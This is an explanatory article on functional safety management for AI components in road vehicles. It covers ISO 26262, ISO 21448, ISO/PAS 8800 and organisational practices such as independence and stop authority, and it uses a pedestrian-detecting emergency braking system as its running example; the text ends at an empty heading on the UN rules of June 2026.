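# Safety management for AI systems: safety plans and activities from concept to operation

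## What is safety management, and what does it mean for an AI system?

Safety management is the organised work a company does to keep the risk from a system acceptable. It consists of policies, roles, plans, reviews and records that establish who is responsible for safety, which activities they carry out and when, what evidence each activity produces, and who may stop a release. Engineers developed the practice for machines and conventional electronics. Manufacturers and standards bodies are now adapting it to products that contain AI.

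The terms used in safety management are older than AI, and engineers use them strictly. Harm means injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. It is never zero, so somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. Functional safety is narrower than safety in the everyday sense. It means freedom from unacceptable risk caused by faults in electrical, electronic or software systems, so it covers a fuel fire only if a malfunction of such a system started the fire.

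Automatic emergency braking in a passenger car uses a forward camera behind the windscreen. One program marks the pedestrians in each camera image, and a second estimates whether the car is about to hit one of them. The system brakes if a collision appears imminent and the driver has not reacted. A person still drives, and the system intervenes only at the last moment. It might fail to brake for someone in the car's path, or brake hard for someone who is not there, with a lorry close behind. The safety work has to start from the car, which is the encompassing system, because harm occurs in and around the car and the pedestrian detector cannot hurt anyone by itself.

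### Why inspecting the finished car is not enough

An inspector can measure a brake disc and reject a bad one because it differs visibly from a good one. Electronics and software fail in other ways. Carmakers' main reference for dealing with these failures is *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), the management part of the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 26262. It names random hardware failures and systematic failures as the risks that functional safety has to cover, and a final inspection gives little protection against either.

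A random hardware failure, such as a cracked solder joint, may happen years after a car leaves the factory. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code that is present in every car produced. If the specification overlooked people pushing bicycles, every car will meet it and still be dangerous. Longer testing helps only to a point because software has more combinations of inputs and internal states than anyone can test. Some evidence is also available only during the work. For example, engineers' reasons for judging a hazard tolerable can't be recovered from a finished car. ISO therefore treats the development, production, service and management processes as influences on functional safety, and sets requirements for them as well as for the product.

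### From IEC 61508 to ISO 26262

The approach comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for functional safety. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, sets out a framework and a safety lifecycle, the ordered set of safety activities from concept to retirement. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its first edition, in 2011, covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The 2018 edition added trucks, buses and motorcycles but still excludes mopeds.

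IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are both due to change soon. Voting on the general requirements of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC has added more detail on people's competence and new requirements on how independent the assurance work must be. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. The third edition of ISO 26262 is in draft, and ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on one of its parts on 14 October 2026. For now, people planning vehicle projects use the 2018 edition.

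### How ISO 26262-2 divides the work

ISO divides safety management into three parts.

- **Overall safety management** belongs to the organisation and holds for all its projects. It covers safety culture, company rules and processes for functional safety, the resolution of safety anomalies, the competence of staff, and quality management. It is a prerequisite for the safety lifecycle of any single product.
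- **Project-dependent safety management** covers the concept and development of one product. Here belong the project's roles, its plan, the reuse of existing parts, the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use), the independent checks and the release for production.
- **Management of production, operation, service and decommissioning** covers what follows release. Its planning begins much earlier, while engineers are still developing the system, because a product that nobody can build, repair or monitor safely needs a different design.

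The scope clause of the same standard divides the work more simply, into organisational and project activities, and counts everything after release as project work. This simpler grouping is probably more useful for AI, because a company may retrain a detector after the cars are on the road, which sends a product already in operation back into development.

Within a project, the safety manager plans the safety activities, coordinates them and tracks their progress. The safety manager's main tool is the safety plan, which lists each activity with its owner, inputs, outputs, timing and completion criteria. Every activity must produce a work product, such as a hazard analysis, a test specification or a signed review. Many activities use work products from earlier phases as inputs, so someone will notice a missing document when they need it, and a reviewer can trace a decision back to the reasons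 for it.

A company can claim compliance with the ISO standard and still leave a requirement unmet in two cases. The first is that it has tailored its safety activities (changed or omitted some for this project) and shown that the requirement does not apply. The second is that it has a rationale for why the non-compliance is acceptable, and someone has evaluated that rationale as the standard prescribes.

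An integrity level determines how strict the remaining requirements are. For each hazardous event, engineers estimate how often people are exposed to the situation, how severe the harm would be, and how well the driver or others at risk could avoid it. These estimates determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Engineers assign the level to a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause", and the detailed requirements they derive from that goal normally inherit it.

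Applied to emergency braking, the method can assign a stricter level to a false alarm than to a missed pedestrian, although the missed pedestrian sounds worse. If the detector misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake, and engineers may take that into account. If the car brakes hard for nothing, its own driver can do little, and avoiding a collision depends on how the driver behind reacts. The result depends heavily on the assumption about the attentive driver, and ISO requires the project to validate assumptions of this kind.

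Development follows the V-model, a process drawn as a V. Engineers work down the left side, writing the safety requirements, then the architecture, then the design of each piece. They then work up the right side, putting the pieces together, verifying them against what was specified on the left, and finally validating the whole system. Hardware and software each have a smaller V inside the system's V. The model assumes that at every step down, someone can write out what the next smaller piece must do.

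### What a learned component is

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that no engineer writes by hand. To build the pedestrian detector, a team first assembles a dataset of camera images in which people have marked every pedestrian. An automatic procedure called training then runs the images through the model, compares its output with the marks, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps a very large number of times. The team keeps some marked images out of training and uses them afterwards to measure how well the detector performs on new images.

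Retraining means running the training procedure again, usually with new or corrected data. This produces a different model, which may do better on the scenes that prompted the change and worse on others that nobody was worried about. Nobody ever writes down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, which is one reason ISO 26262 only partly fits such a component.

### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. It explicitly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when everything works as built. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing steps into the road at dusk, and the detector reports an empty road even though the camera and processor work and the software runs as released. ISO 26262 does not address this error because nothing has malfunctioned.

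ISO covers such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard defines its subject, often shortened to SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in specification or performance that can lead to harm even though nothing is broken. It may lie in what the vehicle as a whole is meant to do. For example, a carmaker might specify emergency braking for people on foot but forget people in wheelchairs. It may also lie in the electronic elements, as with the detector at dusk.

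According to ISO, the standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would include a driver who stops watching the road because the car brakes by itself. It leaves faults to ISO 26262, and neither standard covers cybersecurity threats. ISO does not intend the standard for existing functions, such as airbags, that have well-trusted design and test methods.

The boundary is clear in theory but may be unclear after an accident, because a car that did not brake looks the same from outside whether a chip failed or the detector was never good enough at dusk. Engineers have to find the cause before they know which set of activities failed to prevent the problem.

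### ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in vehicles

In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, specifically for the AI parts of road vehicles. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by AI elements inside the vehicle, meaning the trained model and the AI system around it. ISO attributes this behaviour to insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The document excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle but covers its effects on the vehicle, so a roadside camera that reports objects to the car would matter only through those reports. The document focuses on machine learning, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks.

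ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without replacing either. It tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system. It extends ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies, adding a causal model of where they come from, which engineers use to derive safety requirements and countermeasures. Emergency braking with a learned detector falls under all three documents, but an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 and not ISO 21448. For some AI technology, ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient.

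Hazard analysis is deliberately absent. Engineers perform it for the whole vehicle, under the other standards, and pass the resulting safety requirements down to the AI system. The team that builds the detector has to show that it meets its requirement, but does not decide how serious it would be to miss a pedestrian.

Uses of AI vary so much, and the technology changes so fast, that ISO considers it impossible to give detailed process or product requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk. Its document instead gives principles for building an assurance argument, its term for the safety case, for each project separately. A company could follow the whole document and still have to do most of the work of arguing that its system is safe enough.

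The working content is in clauses 7 to 15.

| Clause | Subject | Illustration from the braking example (not ISO's) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | AI safety management, with a reference lifecycle | Who owns each activity, and how the plan allows for repeated rounds of training |
| 8 | Assurance arguments | The case that the detector is safe enough to trigger the brakes |
| 9 | Derivation of AI safety requirements | A limit on how often the detector may miss a person at a given distance |
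| 10 | Choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures | A radar as a cross-check on the camera |
| 11 | Data | Enough images of children, rain and unlit streets |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Tests on unused images, in simulation and on a track |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Finding out why the detector misses people behind parked cars |
| 14 | Measures during operation | Field data, and approval of a retrained model |
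| 15 | Confidence in development frameworks and tools | Evidence that the training software has not corrupted the model |

PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, which can precede a full standard. ISO 21448, for example, first appeared as a specification in 2019. The full standard replaced it in 2022, when ISO widened the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on operation.

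ISO has now begun that process for ISO/PAS 8800. It marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned an earlier pair of revision projects. On 7 October 2026 it registered two new projects, both for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts. *Part 2* will contain the AI safety lifecycle and general requirements that apply to any AI technology and any application. Later parts will refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. A companion project, begun on 2 June 2026, will show how ISO/PAS 8800 applies to automotive use cases.

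The two new parts are still at an early stage, and cars take years to develop. A project that writes its safety plan against the 2024 text may well reach its release decision after a successor has appeared. By then, the guidance on machine learning, now in a single document, will probably be in its own part. ISO 21448 has also been marked for revision since October 2025.

### General-purpose models

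All of these documents are written for vehicles. A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or a coding assistant, is not part of one particular system and has no short list of uses. Often no company plays the carmaker's role of analysing the hazards and setting requirements, so the model's developer has to do much of that work itself. Such developers use a second, newer family of processes. The best known are frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which risks a developer assesses and what it does when a model reaches given thresholds.

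## Why does a safety process written for conventional software not fit a learned model?

ISO 26262 shows the mismatch most clearly because it lists the activities that software engineers must carry out. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the principle behind the standard's software part. Engineers develop a program with enough rigour, for its integrity level, that the remaining risk should be acceptable, rather than measuring how often it fails and reducing that rate. This only works if the activities expose mistakes, and several of them can't do that for a pedestrian detector trained on images.

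### Seven assumptions behind the process

| Assumption | Safety activity that fails or weakens | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can write a complete specification | Checking each design step against the one above it | A partial specification, plus written requirements for the dataset |
| Each requirement traces to code | Following a requirement to the lines that implement it, and back | Following it to dataset requirements and test results |
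| Code review and structural coverage reveal errors | Reading the code and measuring how much of it the tests ran | Review of data and training, tests across the operating conditions, sensitivity tests |
| The same input gives a predictable result | Testing a few examples from each group of similar inputs | Statistical tests on many images, and tests with added noise or haze |
| A change has local effects | Limiting the retest to the changed module and its neighbours | Retesting the whole model and comparing it with the old one |
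| Tools only translate | Checking a tool's output against the source code | Checks on training software, labelling tools and settings |
| A released version keeps its behaviour while the world holds still | Approving the product once, before release | Field monitoring and repeated review of the safety case |

The lack of a specification is the most serious problem, because the whole left side of the V model depends on having one. Salay and Czarnecki illustrate the difficulty by trying to define a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person sitting in a wheelchair. "Less than 8 feet tall" includes the wheelchair user, but also includes dogs and dustbins. A program that checks for legs also needs a definition of a leg in pixels, which is no easier to write.

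A set of training images cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible input, while the images are a finite sample that may not be representative. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want engineers to specify whatever they can, even if the result is incomplete. One useful kind of partial specification is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a certain way. If F is the detector and g shifts the content of an image one pixel to the right, then F(g(I)) = F(I) should hold for every image I. Engineers can use invariants to generate training images and to check the finished model. For behavior they cannot specify, they have to rely on requirements for the dataset, which should include more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous.

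They also propose a decision gate before any of this work. If programmers can meet a safety requirement acceptably with ordinary code, the project must not use machine learning for it. This rules out machine learning for "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", which programmers can handle with radar or laser ranging, but not for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres".

Engineers confirm that conventional software fulfils all its requirements by tracing each one to code. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a talk for the certification company exida, lists tracing among the techniques that do not apply directly to typical AI models. No group of a model's parameters corresponds to a requirement about wheelchair users, for instance. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British standards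 body BSI, traces the requirements through the data instead. For example, a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres leads to a minimum score for the model, which leads to a requirement for images of every workable combination of rain, fog, glare and similar features. This trace is weaker than one that ends in code, because a line of code does the same thing every time, while images of fog in the dataset only make the model more likely to cope with fog.

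Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. Low coverage points to untested code or to functions that nobody asked for. Camera images are usually processed by a neural network, whose software performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image. A few images may therefore be enough for full coverage, without showing how the network performs at dusk. Reading the parameters doesn't help either, since a large network may have hundreds of millions of them (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018, *Safely Entering the Deep*). Review is more useful for simpler kinds of model, because reviewers know what a pedestrian looks like and can spot errors in the model's logic. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that projects choose the most interpretable model that can do the job and justify any other choice in the safety case.

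A detector with fixed parameters will normally give the same answer for the same image. But Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) point out in *Automotive safety and machine learning* that small changes in the input can alter a neural network's answer, so one passed test is weak evidence of how the network will handle similar scenes. Hawkins describes a robustness test in which engineers add artificial haze to images until the model drops below its required score. The number of images needed is a statistical problem that belongs to the release decision.

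Programmers can often confine a correction to one module and show that the rest of the program does not depend on it, but retraining a learned model can change every parameter. Even retraining on identical data may produce a different model, because training usually starts from random values.

The tools matter more for the same reason. A compiler turns source code into machine code, and engineers can compare the two. Training software helps determine what the detector does, through settings such as how far each step moves the parameters. A bug there, or in the program used to label pedestrians in the training data, may make the detector slightly worse without crashing any software. In clause 15, ISO/PAS 8800 treats AI development frameworks separately from other tools and adds principles for training and evaluation.

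Finally, the safety evidence for a detector with frozen parameters comes from particular streets in particular years, so it can become outdated even though the detector does not change. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, conclude that in-service monitoring must continuously verify that the assumptions made during training still hold. Conventional code also rests on assumptions about the world, but its engineers have usually written more of them down, whereas a dataset contains many that nobody noticed.

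### What still applies

Much of the conventional process still applies. Skoglund and colleagues keep ISO 26262 for the complete vehicle function and everything in it that is not AI, including ordinary programs inside the AI system, such as one that resizes camera images. The AI system as a whole and the trained model need the tailored process of ISO/PAS 8800.

In the braking example, ISO 26262 still covers the camera electronics, the processor, the code that decides when to brake, and the hazard analysis of the car. Configuration control, which records exactly which version of each item went into a product, works as before but also has to cover datasets, labels, training settings and parameters.

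Engineers can also put a conventional safeguard around the model. Skoglund and colleagues studied a model that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. A simple monitor without AI uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high integrity level with familiar methods. However, unless the monitor catches every dangerous failure of the model, some of the safety requirements still apply to the model.

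That condition is hard to meet in pedestrian detection, because a program that could reliably spot an overlooked person in a camera image would itself be a pedestrian detector. A radar that reports any obstacle partly meets the condition.

### How a hazard arises without a fault

An accident involving a learned component may result from a functional insufficiency rather than a fault. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a post by the testing and certification company UL Solutions, gives the example of a dataset that lacks one kind of animal because its specification was insufficient. The trained model may then miss such an animal or mistake it for something else. This insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only under a triggering condition, in this case the animal's presence on the road.

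The same chain can run through the pedestrian detector:

1. The dataset requirements mention adults, children and cyclists but not wheelchair users, so the team collects very few images of them.
2. Training produces a detector that recognises standing people well and seated people poorly. This is the functional insufficiency.
3. A wheelchair user crosses the road at dusk, which is the triggering condition.
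4. The detector reports an empty road. This is the hazardous output.
5. The car does not brake, and whether anyone is hurt depends on the driver.

A diagnostic check of the car would find nothing, and testing may not reveal the problem either. If the test images came from the same collection, they also contain few wheelchair users, so the overall score stays high.

Engineers therefore have to look beyond the component that produced the wrong output. Skoglund and colleagues place the root causes of AI errors in the safety requirements, the dataset or the design of the model. Adding images to the dataset will not help if, for example, the camera's resolution is too low to show a seated person at the required distance.

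### What researchers found when they checked ISO 26262 method by method

Years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, Salay and Czarnecki examined how the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 applies to machine learning. Their counts are dated but still a useful measure of the gap between the standard and machine learning. They went through every requirement in Part 6, which covers software, and counted 83 methods. For verification and testing, they calculated what fraction of the methods stays usable when either the specification or the ability to interpret the model is missing. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four integrity levels.

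| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable model. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but it should be no higher than 26% for verification and 52% for testing. The 97% looks high in any case, because O'Brien lists unit, module and branch testing among the techniques that do not apply directly to typical AI models. The scores also count methods without weighting them by how much each contributes to safety.

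Henriksson and colleagues present a milder picture. They started from the 75 techniques examined in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), 34 of which concern single software units. At ASIL D, 27 of the 34 are highly recommended, and only seven of the 27 need adapting. But the seven include inspection, static code analysis and two measures of structural coverage, which are among the main ways of finding mistakes in a finished unit. Many of the other 20 are coding rules, such as initialising variables, that have little bearing on whether a detector finds people.

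Henriksson and colleagues also asked two functional safety experts what to do about the seven. Both wanted requirements on a network's training and architecture, because nobody can interpret the connections inside it. They considered a network's sensitivity to disturbances more important than its branch coverage. Two interviews are weak evidence, but later practice has been consistent with their views.

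Borg and colleagues held six workshops with the Swedish automotive industry and surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017, 20 of whom worked mainly in the automotive field. Twenty-nine respondents said their organisations recognised that verifying machine learning was difficult, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared. The workshops left basic questions open, such as whether a neural network counts as one software unit and whether engineers may treat a misclassification like a hardware failure, with a target rate. Borg and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would probably take new standards rather than incremental updates.

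### The gap analysis in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is a new document, but its Annex C contains a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance and adds no requirements. In the August 2024 draft, it spends about one page on tailoring Part 4, which covers system-level development, and about six on tailoring Part 6, which covers software. This suggests that most of the gap is in the software part, where Salay and Czarnecki had looked. The draft's introduction also lists Part 8, on supporting processes such as configuration management, as a source of clauses to tailor. A separate annex covers how to identify software units within neural networks, one of the questions raised in the Swedish workshops.

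ISO has kept some of the old test methods. According to Hawkins, engineers still derive test cases with an appropriate mix of four methods from Part 6: analysing the requirements, dividing inputs into equivalence classes, testing boundary values, and guessing where errors are likely. Salay and Czarnecki had already judged all four usable with a partial specification. But O'Brien said in September 2025 that there was no agreement yet on how to meet the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, such as how to show that a company has reduced the risk from AI to an acceptable level.

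### Correcting a threshold and retraining a detector

Two corrections to the emergency braking system show the practical difference. In the first, the system should brake when the estimated time to collision falls below 1.6 seconds, but a programmer typed 0.6. An engineer finds the line, changes the number and has a colleague review it. Tests just above and below 1.6 seconds show whether the program now meets the requirement. The engineers then repeat the integration tests and the relevant braking tests in the car, because braking earlier could also cause more unnecessary braking. If the requirement contained the wrong number, they have to correct that too and ask where it came from.

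The other correction is for missed wheelchair users, and there is no line of code to change. The team first has to find out why the detector misses them. If the cause is the training data, the team has to decide what the new images should show, such as powered chairs, people pushing a chair, and chairs half hidden behind parked cars. It then collects and labels the images, keeps some of them out of training, and retrains the detector.

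The new detector may find more wheelchair users than the old one but fewer children, or it may trigger braking for shopping trolleys. The team has to test everything again, including scenes that the old detector handled well. Even then, the team can only show that misses have become rarer.

The table compares what the two corrections reopen. The AI work products are based on those in Hawkins's example, applied here to emergency braking.

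| Work product | Wrong threshold in the code | Missed wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle hazard analysis | Checked, normally unchanged | Checked, normally unchanged |
| Braking code, its review and unit tests | Reopened for one module | Unchanged unless the detector's outputs change |
| Input space definition and AI safety requirements | Unchanged | Reopened, to cover wheelchair users explicitly |
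| Dataset requirements, dataset safety analysis and datasets | Unchanged | Reopened |
| Trained model and development log | Unchanged | New model, with the reasons for choosing it |
| AI verification report | Unchanged | Redone for all groups and conditions |
| List of known insufficiencies | Unchanged | Reopened, as the new model may have different ones |
| Integration and vehicle validation reports | Reopened for braking | Reopened for detection and braking |
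| Safety case, configuration record and release decision | Reopened | Reopened |

A company that expects to retrain often can prepare for much of this in advance, with procedures that belong to its planning for operation.

### Is this old systems engineering under new names?

An experienced aerospace manager surveyed by Borg and colleagues remarked that people were already using machine learning 30 years earlier and called it neural nets. The literature they reviewed gives this view some support: 29 of the 64 papers appeared between 2002 and 2007, and most of those concerned neural networks in adaptive flight controllers. A 2006 book from a NASA-sponsored project already recommended putting training data and network architecture under configuration control. It also described development as highly iterative and recommended verification in every iteration. Much of this reappears in ISO/PAS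 8800.

The sceptics are therefore right about much of the process. Configuration control, change management, independent monitors and field monitoring are familiar activities applied to new things. Specifications for conventional software can also be incomplete, for example when the people writing the requirements forget wheelchair users.

Conventional software and the learned detector differ in how they can be specified and verified. When someone notices an omission in conventional software, programmers can usually add a rule, and reviewers can read it. For the detector, the team can only add examples and measure the result. The NASA-sponsored book's editor concluded that verification techniques had to evolve for neural networks. The manager also said that machine learning brings a new element into safety engineering, or at least shifts the emphasis towards resilience, because the system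 has to be prepared for a wrong classification. A carmaker with disciplined systems engineering can reuse much of its management process, but it needs new kinds of evidence that the detector works.

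## What must an organisation have in place before a project starts?

A project team can choose its tests and write its plan, but only the company can provide an independent reviewer, a second budget and permission to miss a launch date. It has to do so before the team comes under deadline pressure. The elements of overall safety management are much the same for cars, aircraft and medical devices. A learned component adds few new elements, but it changes what most of the existing ones have to cover.

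### A policy with risk acceptance criteria

In a safety policy, top management commits the company to safety goals and ways of working. The New Zealand Civil Aviation Authority's *Components of an SMS* lists typical commitments, such as providing adequate resources and not punishing staff for reporting problems. Model aviation rules published by the UK Flight Safety Committee (UKFSC) also require safety objectives and recommend linking them to measurable indicators.

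Such a policy guides few decisions until it includes risk acceptance criteria, which are rules for how much residual risk the company will accept. Management has to set these criteria before the test results arrive, or the project team will be tempted to accept whatever level of risk the system has reached. A criterion may compare the system with a human driver or an older product, set a maximum rate of harm, or require engineers to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

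According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the new UN rules on automated driving require a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected that the draft did not define the baseline driver or explain how to show equivalence. A company that adopts the human-driver criterion still has to quantify it.

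With AI, the policy also has to deal with errors that affect some groups of people more than others. A criterion based on average performance would accept a retrained pedestrian detector that misses fewer people overall but more children. If management wants to reject such a version, it has to write a minimum performance for each group into the criteria before anyone knows which group would be worse off.

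### Named responsibility at the top

UKFSC's model rules require every aviation company to identify an "Accountable Executive" and give that person's name to the state. The executive then can't treat safety as a lower department's responsibility. EASA's *Safety Management System and Management System*, which describes the European Union's aviation framework, also lists clearly defined accountabilities first among the core duties.

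Responsibility for a learned component is easy to lose because the work is split among several groups. One group collects images, a contractor labels them, another group trains the detector and a fourth builds it into the car. If the labelling instructions omit wheelchair users, each group can say it did its part correctly. The company therefore needs a named owner for each dataset and each model, and someone who decides when a model has to be retrained. All of them should have a reporting line to the accountable executive.

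### Independence, and the authority to stop a release

A safety function is independent if the people who judge safety don't depend on the people who would suffer from an unfavourable judgement. A team that reports to a project manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is not independent, however conscientious its members are.

ISO 26262-2 treats independence as a matter of degree. It defines four levels for the people who check important work products:

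- **I0:** the check is a recommendation, but if the company carries it out, someone other than the author must do it.
- **I1:** someone other than the author must carry out the check.
- **I2:** the checker must come from outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority over the release.

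The required level of independence depends on the work product and generally rises with the integrity level. Small companies may struggle to provide it. The New Zealand Civil Aviation Authority describes one solution for organisations in which the senior person for safety also runs operations. When the two roles conflict, an independent employee or contractor steps in.

To assess a learned component independently, the safety function needs a separate reporting line, its own budget for collecting and labelling data, enough computing power to run its own tests, and access to the training records. A reviewer who tests the pedestrian detector only on the development team's images will miss any failures those images don't reveal, even if the reviewer reports to someone outside the team.

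The organisation also needs someone with the authority to stop work on safety grounds. Flight Test Safety's *FTSW 2022 Tutorial Reference Pack* (2022), written for people who test new aircraft, recommends an independent safety officer for organisations of any size. The officer reports to upper management and should be able to stop testing when safety concerns arise. A company that adopts this arrangement should write down who may overrule the officer and require that person to record the reasons. Otherwise a manager can cancel a stop privately and leave no record.

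A conventional car has one main release, the start of production, but a car with a learned detector may have another with each update of the model. The authority to stop has to cover each update, and it should extend to withdrawing a version or switching off a function across the whole fleet. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

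### Competence and suppliers

Competence management means deciding what knowledge each role needs, checking that the people in those roles have it, and training or replacing them if they don't. A proposed wording for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, focuses on the qualifications and experience of people whose decisions affect safety.

One person rarely has all the knowledge needed to manage the safety of an AI system. *Developing a Safety Management System for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry* (Wichner, Wishart and colleagues, 2024) points out that experts in automotive safety may not know machine learning in depth, while experts in transport operations may not know automotive engineering. A safety engineer who reviews a pedestrian detector has to understand sampling error and recognise when test images have leaked into the training data. The machine-learning engineers need enough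 safety knowledge to see why a missed pedestrian at 20 metres matters more than one at 200. People who write labelling instructions also make safety decisions, although few companies would have counted this as a safety role ten years ago.

Carmakers buy many parts from suppliers, and may buy the camera and its detector as one unit. For conventional parts, the carmaker gives the supplier safety requirements and gets evidence that the part meets them. With a learned part, the supplier may consider its dataset a trade secret, or may have started from a model that another company trained on data nobody in the supply chain has seen. The contract should therefore cover at least a description of the data, notice before any retraining, test results broken down by group and condition, and the exchange of data collected on the road.

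Dividing this responsibility can be hard. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, considers letting suppliers obtain approval for an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. Authorities could then audit the supplier independently and would not have to reassess the same system for every vehicle type. But the requirements are difficult to split, a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

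### Escalation, internal audit and safety culture

An escalation channel takes a concern from the person who noticed it to someone who can act on it, bypassing that person's manager if necessary. Under ISO 26262-2, the organisation must have a process for resolving safety anomalies, and people can't close an anomaly just because the deadline has arrived. EASA requires internal reporting in line with "just culture", which means that a company doesn't punish people for honest mistakes but still acts against gross negligence and deliberate violations.

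A learned detector makes it harder to decide what to report. It is expected to miss some pedestrians, so a single miss may look normal. The company has to define in advance which misses to report, for example any that would have led to a collision, or several that involve the same kind of person. The reporting channel must also be open to contractors, because the people who label images and drive test cars often see a pattern before the engineers do.

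An internal audit examines whether people follow the company's processes and whether those processes work, whereas a technical review examines one product. For AI, an auditor might usefully pick one released model and ask the team to show which images, labels and settings produced it, who approved it and which known weaknesses they accepted. If the team can't answer, the problem probably affects other models too.

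Safety culture is the shared habits and values that determine what people do when safety conflicts with cost or schedule. ISO 26262-2 requires organisations to create and maintain one, and gives examples of good and bad signs. In a weak culture, cost and schedule always take priority over safety, nobody can trace who made a decision, and the company relies heavily on testing at the end of development. Machine-learning teams are particularly prone to relying on late testing, because they usually train a model, measure it and then correct the problems they find.

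Rules also handle culture worse than any other element. Wichner and colleagues found no mention of it in the US aviation regulation on safety management, even though the aviation industry strongly promotes it. An early framework from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, mentions culture only briefly, and as an outcome rather than something to manage. The nuclear and chemical industries have gone further by defining the attributes of a healthy culture. An auditor can't measure these directly, but can ask how many concerns staff reported last year, how long the company took to resolve them, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to stop a release. Investigators have blamed accidents on weak organisation often enough that these questions are worth asking.

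### The aviation model and how it reached driving

Aviation combines these elements into a safety management system (SMS). The idea is older than its use in aviation. Wichner and colleagues trace discussion of it to the 1970s, when regulators could no longer keep up with increasingly complex technology and wanted companies to take on more of the work. Shipping adopted a safety management code in 1993. The International Civil Aviation Organization published its first manual on the subject in 2006, and the United States made an SMS compulsory for larger airlines in 2015.

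The aviation model has four components:

- **Safety policy** sets the objectives, responsibilities and resources.
- **Safety risk management** identifies hazards, assesses their risks and introduces controls.
- **Safety assurance** checks whether the controls work in practice, through monitoring, audits and investigations.
- **Safety promotion** consists of training and communication, so that staff know the hazards and their own duties.

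The components form a loop. If an airline finds during safety assurance that crews regularly skip a checklist item, it returns to risk management, changes the procedure and retrains the crews. A carmaker could use the same loop when reports from the road show that the detector misses people in wheelchairs.

Regulators and industry groups applied the model to automated driving with few changes. An earlier EU regulation on type approval required manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS). Wichner and colleagues found that the EU regulation, the UN's drafts and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's framework all closely followed the model's four components.

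They consider the four components of an aviation SMS too narrow for automated driving. Thousands of aviation regulations already cover matters such as records, training and the traceability of parts, so an aviation SMS can leave these out. Automated driving has no comparable rules. Even airlines find the four components insufficient, and the International Air Transport Association's audit standard adds supplier management, security, incident management and the management of change. SMS rules can also cover too few organisations. The US aviation rule did not cover aircraft manufacturers until 2024, although Boeing had committed to an SMS in 2019, after the 737 MAX accidents.

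As an alternative, a committee of the engineering society SAE is drafting a framework of five elements: safety culture management, safety planning, governance, risk management and lifecycle management. Wichner, who works for the robotaxi company Waymo, and Wishart are on that committee, so they are partly arguing for their own project. Their point about the missing regulations is still persuasive, and it applies even more to datasets, because road vehicles have even fewer established rules for datasets than for parts.

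### The UN rules of June 2026

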